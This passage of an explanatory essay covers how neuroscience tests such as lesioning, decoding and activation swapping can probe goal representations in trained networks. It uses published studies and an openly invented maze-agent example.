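Most of the rodent tests have a network version, and many are easier to run on a network than on a rat. A researcher can read every activation, repeat a run exactly, and train more copies of the agent to check whether a result holds across them. But full access doesn't make the results easy to interpret. "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers already understood, and the analyses found structure in the data but didn't adequately explain how the chip processes information.

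### The microprocessor study

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip that ran the Apple I. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors and analyzed the activity while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, games for an Atari console that used an almost identical chip.

In one experiment, Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 186 were each necessary for just one game, according to Communications of the ACM. These only do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, so it would be misleading to call some of them Donkey Kong transistors. The activity of some transistors also varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel displayed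 on the screen, although the examples in the paper have no direct connection with brightness.

Jonas and Kording agree that brains differ from processors in many ways, but see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains. They do think they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had performed only one computation at a time. The goal tests come closer to that condition than starting up a whole game does, because they compare runs that differ in the goal and as little else as possible.

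In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) responded to the chip study by arguing that researchers need to remove several parts at once. They evolved a small network to play Space Invaders, which averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Silencing unit 0 hardly changed the network's score. But cutting only that unit's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, presumably because the unit stayed active and sent out the wrong signals.

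They then silenced many combinations of units and calculated a Shapley value for each one, which is its average contribution to the score:

φᵢ = average of [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the score when only the units in S work. To get the average, one adds the units back in many random orders, and S is the set of units added before unit i. By this measure, unit 0 was the most important in the network.

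The two methods can disagree when units are redundant. Suppose two units can do the same job, so the network scores 10 if at least one works and 0 if neither does. Removing either one leaves the score at 10, so removing them one at a time suggests that neither matters. In the Shapley calculation, whichever unit is added first raises the score by 10 and the other adds 0, so each gets an average value of 5.

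A goal signal can have a backup in other units. If silencing the signal has no effect, the researcher needs to silence it together with other groups of units before concluding that the agent doesn't use it. Each additional unit doubles the number of combinations, so in a large network researchers can test only groups of units or a random sample of combinations.

### Grid-like units and the choice of training

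Retraining matters because two networks can solve the same task with different representations. The best-known dispute about this concerns grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire when an animal is at points on a hexagonal grid. Several groups have reported that similar units appear in networks trained to track position from speed and direction of movement.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to track position. Most succeeded, but few developed even one clearly grid-like unit. Such units appeared only in networks trained to report their position in a code where each output responds positively near one place and negatively in a ring around it. The width of this response determined the spacing of the grid.

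On the other side, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, also found that the output code was essential, along with a rule that activations can't be negative. They consider both simple and biologically plausible, and explain mathematically why these constraints produce hexagons. According to Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Sorscher's group argued in a separate reply that their theory already covered the critics' results, and released software in which a more ordinary output code also produced a lattice. Schaeffer's group adds that this lattice was square, and that it vanished when they randomly switched off fewer units during training, although the network still tracked its position well.

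In *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) reviewed the dispute. They don't think sensitivity to exact settings is a fatal objection, since the brain could use the settings that work. They consider the output code a more serious problem, because real place cells don't fit it well. They also conclude that tracking position helps explain grid cells when combined with other requirements, such as low energy use.

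Some networks are therefore likely to reach their targets without the representation found in rats, and others to have it only because of how they were trained. The position map in the foraging agents of Simmons-Edler and colleagues, for example, depended on also training the agents to report their position. Even if a network's activations predict the activity of a rat's neurons, the network may not share the rat's representation. The later paper by Schaeffer and colleagues reports that such predictions tend to improve simply because a network's activity varies along more dimensions.

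### What single units can reveal

Researchers have long assumed that one unit often serves several unrelated functions. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that this is mostly wrong for image and language models. The most famous counterexample was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. *Media Monitor* also quotes critics, including Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

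A month later, Shone and Dunlap published related results from Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). They looked at what a neuron contributes to a language model's output as well as at what makes it fire. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons chosen in this way steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do.

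It therefore makes sense to look at single units first. But a unit with one main job doesn't necessarily represent a goal, because the job could be to signal "about to turn left". A network may also use many units to represent a goal. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each token to keep their predictions nearly the same. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. None of this work examined the memory units of a recurrent maze agent, which may be harder or easier to interpret.

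### Controls for an intervention

Editing a network's activations can put it in a state it never enters on its own. Suppose a unit is at −1 whenever the agent is heading west and at +1 whenever it is heading east. To remove this information, a researcher might set the unit to its average, 0. The network has never had to act on a 0 there, so its behavior afterward may reveal little about how it normally works. Copying activations from a real run reduces this risk.

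Five precautions catch most of the resulting mistakes:

- **No change.** Copy a run's activations into that same run. The behaviour should stay exactly the same, and if it doesn't, there is an error in the code.
- **Random direction.** Change the activations by the same amount in a random direction. Any effect this has comes from disturbing the network.
- **Wrong target.** Use the activations for some other target. The agent should go to that one, and not to the target the researcher was hoping for.
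- **Same goal from another run.** Copy from a run with the same goal in a different maze. If the agent changes its destination, the copied activity carries something besides the goal.
- **Full runs.** Let the agent finish, and count where it arrives as well as what it does next.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, ran tests similar to most of these. Their recurrent network predicts how two discs move and collide. They edited its 192 memory values once, to change the speed of one disc along one axis, then had it predict the next 12 steps without further input. Before testing small edits, they checked that the network predicted the right future when its input showed the changed speed, and when they replaced its whole memory. Without these checks, they couldn't have told whether a small edit failed because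 it was too small or because the network couldn't predict that future.

Editing four dimensions was enough to change a disc's speed. The researchers then stopped adjusting the procedure and repeated it on three newly trained copies of the network. Two copies passed, both with and without collisions. The third failed because the edit succeeded in only 71% of the cases without a collision. Random edits of the same size failed in all three copies. When the researchers tried to change a disc's position instead, the edit failed the comparison with random edits and edits to the wrong disc.

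Full runs matter because one changed action affects everything the agent observes afterwards. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, studied pairs of language models that play a game for ten rounds. They found a direction d in the activations h that distinguishes cooperative messages from selfish ones, and balanced the examples so that it didn't just reflect the partner's last move. They then removed it at every choice of action:

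h′ = h − (h·d)d

Here d has length 1. The models switched between actions more often than in matched games without the edit. Replaying old games and measuring only the next choice would not have shown how each new move changed the partner's later moves.

### A cue and two targets

Pedamonti, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability*, trained agents to choose an arm of a T-maze using a cue located near the start. When the agents could see only the squares around them, those with a recurrent memory learned all four versions of the task. Those without one settled on always turning right, which is correct in three of the four. When the agents could see the whole maze, including the cue, both kinds learned all four versions. A test of memory therefore has to hide the cue before the agent chooses. A good average score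 may also come from a simple habit, such as always turning right.

The following example uses a similar agent. It is hypothetical, and all its numbers are invented.

The agent has 128 memory units and sees the walls of the maze throughout. On the first step it also sees a cue. Blue or a star means the reward is in the west corner, and yellow or a moon means it is in the east corner. A number next to the cue shows whether the reward is 1 or 2. The cue disappears, and the agent waits behind a gate for ten steps. The mazes are plain or crossed, as in the earlier design, so the left corridor leads to the west corner only in the plain ones. Both corners are always equally far away.

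The agent can see the walls while it waits, so it can either store the corner or compute the turn immediately and store only the turn. Both methods earn the same reward.

The researchers freeze the weights and run the agent in 4,000 new mazes, 1,000 for each combination of corner and layout. The agent reaches the correct corner in 94% of plain mazes and 91% of crossed ones, and goes to the wrong corner in the other 300 runs. An agent that always made the same turn for a given cue would fail in every crossed maze, so this agent must be combining the cue with the layout.

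Using correct runs in plain mazes, the researchers train linear decoders to predict the corner from activations at the last step before the gate opens. Decoders trained on either of two groups of ten units do very well, but it is still unclear whether either group represents the goal. A decoder trained on the pixels at that step scores 50%, because the cue is gone. A decoder trained on activations from an untrained network shown the same images scores 57%, so a faint trace of the cue remains even without learning.

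| Decoder test | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New plain mazes | 97% | 98% |
| Plain mazes with cues left out of training | 94% | 97% |
| Trained on plain mazes, tested on crossed ones | 95% | 4% |
| Trained and tested on a mix with 75% plain mazes | 95% | 74% |
| Plain mazes, trained on a reward of 1, tested on 2 | 94% | 97% |
| Error runs, compared with the corner reached | 81% | 42% |

The crossed mazes separate the agent's goal from its first turn, much as the Honeycomb maze separated rats' goal from their direction of movement by often making them step away from it. Group B's decoder is wrong in nearly all the crossed mazes, so it must be decoding the first turn rather than the goal.

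In the mixed mazes, group B's 74% is no better than the chance level of about 75% given by a matched shuffle, which shuffles only among runs with the same first turn. A free shuffle gives a chance level of 50%, which would make the 74% look like a weak goal signal.

Both groups pass the reward test, which resembles Duvelle and colleagues' change in the number of pellets. For group B, this means only that the agent turns the same way for small and large rewards. For group A, the researchers also check the decoder's output, which ranges from −1 for west to +1 for east. Doubling the reward moves the output by 0.03, far less than one would expect if it represented the value of the west corner.

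On error runs, like the runs to wrong wells in Basu's experiment, group B's decoder indicates the corner the agent reached 42% of the time. This figure looks like noise because it combines two very different rates, 90% of the 120 errors in plain mazes and 10% of the 180 in crossed ones. That difference would be expected if the group represents the turn the agent is about to make.

Group A indicates the corner reached in 95% of errors in plain mazes but only 72% in crossed ones. In most of the other 28% of crossed-maze errors, the agent probably had the right corner in memory but took the wrong corridor, which is easier to do when corridors cross. If so, the corner reached is the wrong label for those runs, and the 81% underestimates how well group A tracks the goal. If group A accurately recorded the cue and was unrelated to the agent's choice, it would indicate the cued corner on nearly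 all error runs.

### Swapping the goal

The researchers now select 500 plain mazes in which the cue indicates west and the agent turns left and gets there. They fix the random numbers that determine its actions, so that it does the same thing every time unless they intervene. Then they copy one group's activations from other runs and count how often the agent ends up in the east corner:

| Source of the copied activations | Group A copied | Group B copied |
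|---|---|---|
| The same run | 0% | 0% |
| Another run to the west, turning left | 2% | 2% |
| Run to the east, turning right | 85% | 80% |
| Run to the east, turning left | 83% | 3% |
| Run to the west, turning right | 4% | 78% |
| Random change of the same size | 5% | 6% |

A researcher who copied only from eastward runs in other plain mazes, as in the third row, would conclude that both groups represent the goal. The next two rows use crossed mazes as the source, which separates the two groups. Copying group A's activations from a run that turned left to reach the east corner sends the agent east, although it now has to turn right to get there. With group B's activations from such a run, the agent still turns left and goes west as before.

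The reverse swap, from westward runs into eastward ones, also works for group A, in 81% of cases. With only two targets, the first swap could appear to work even if the edit merely disrupted the agent's memory and the agent then tended to go east. In that case, the reverse swap would not work. A third corner would allow a stronger wrong-target test.

The timing of the swap also matters. The researchers try the swap at each waiting step on a separate set of mazes, and find that they have to change group A about five steps before the gate opens, and group B at the last step. Apparently the network keeps recalculating the turn from group A and the walls. It overwrites any early change to group B. If the researchers wait until the last step to change group A, the agent still goes left because the old turn is already in group B. Anyone who tested only the last step would wrongly conclude that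 the agent doesn't use group A.

In the 83% row, the first turn changes in 88% of runs, but some of these agents then turn round and go west after all. Other memory units may still hold the location of the original corner. Swapping group A together with other groups would show which ones. Fakhar and Hilgetag silenced units in combination for the same reason.

Finally, the researchers train five more agents from different random starting weights. They repeat the whole search in each agent, since the same unit can play different roles in different networks. In four of the agents they find a group that passes every test. In the fifth they find only units that represent the turn, although that agent reaches the correct corner as often as the others. The claim that group A represents the goal still holds for the original agent, but the researchers can't say that training on this task always produces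 such a group.

The table lists the tests from the example and two others, together with the animal experiments behind them.

| Test in animals | Form in a network | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Place or turn on a plus maze | Layouts in which a fixed turn leads to the wrong target | The agent may be following a routine, with no target to decode |
| Same place and direction, different goals | Decoder trained on plain mazes and tested on crossed ones | Near 0%, it reads the turn; near 50%, it may read a mixture |
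| Matched shuffles on the ten-well track | Labels exchanged only among runs with the same first turn | The turn is enough to explain the score |
| More or fewer pellets at the same goal | Same target and distance, different reward | The activity depends on value |
| Runs to the wrong well | Decoder output compared with the target reached | The activity follows the cue, or the agent lost its way |
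| Old wells restored in a third block | Objective changed and changed back, with memory kept | The supposed standing goal may be drift |
| Silencing neurons during a run | Activations replaced with those from random runs | No effect: the agent doesn't use them, or has a backup |
| Activating a chosen goal, so far only in flies | Activations copied from a run with the same turn and another target | The activity isn't the goal, has a backup, or changed at the wrong time |
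| Repeating the experiment in more animals | Whole search repeated in retrained copies | The result may hold for only one network |
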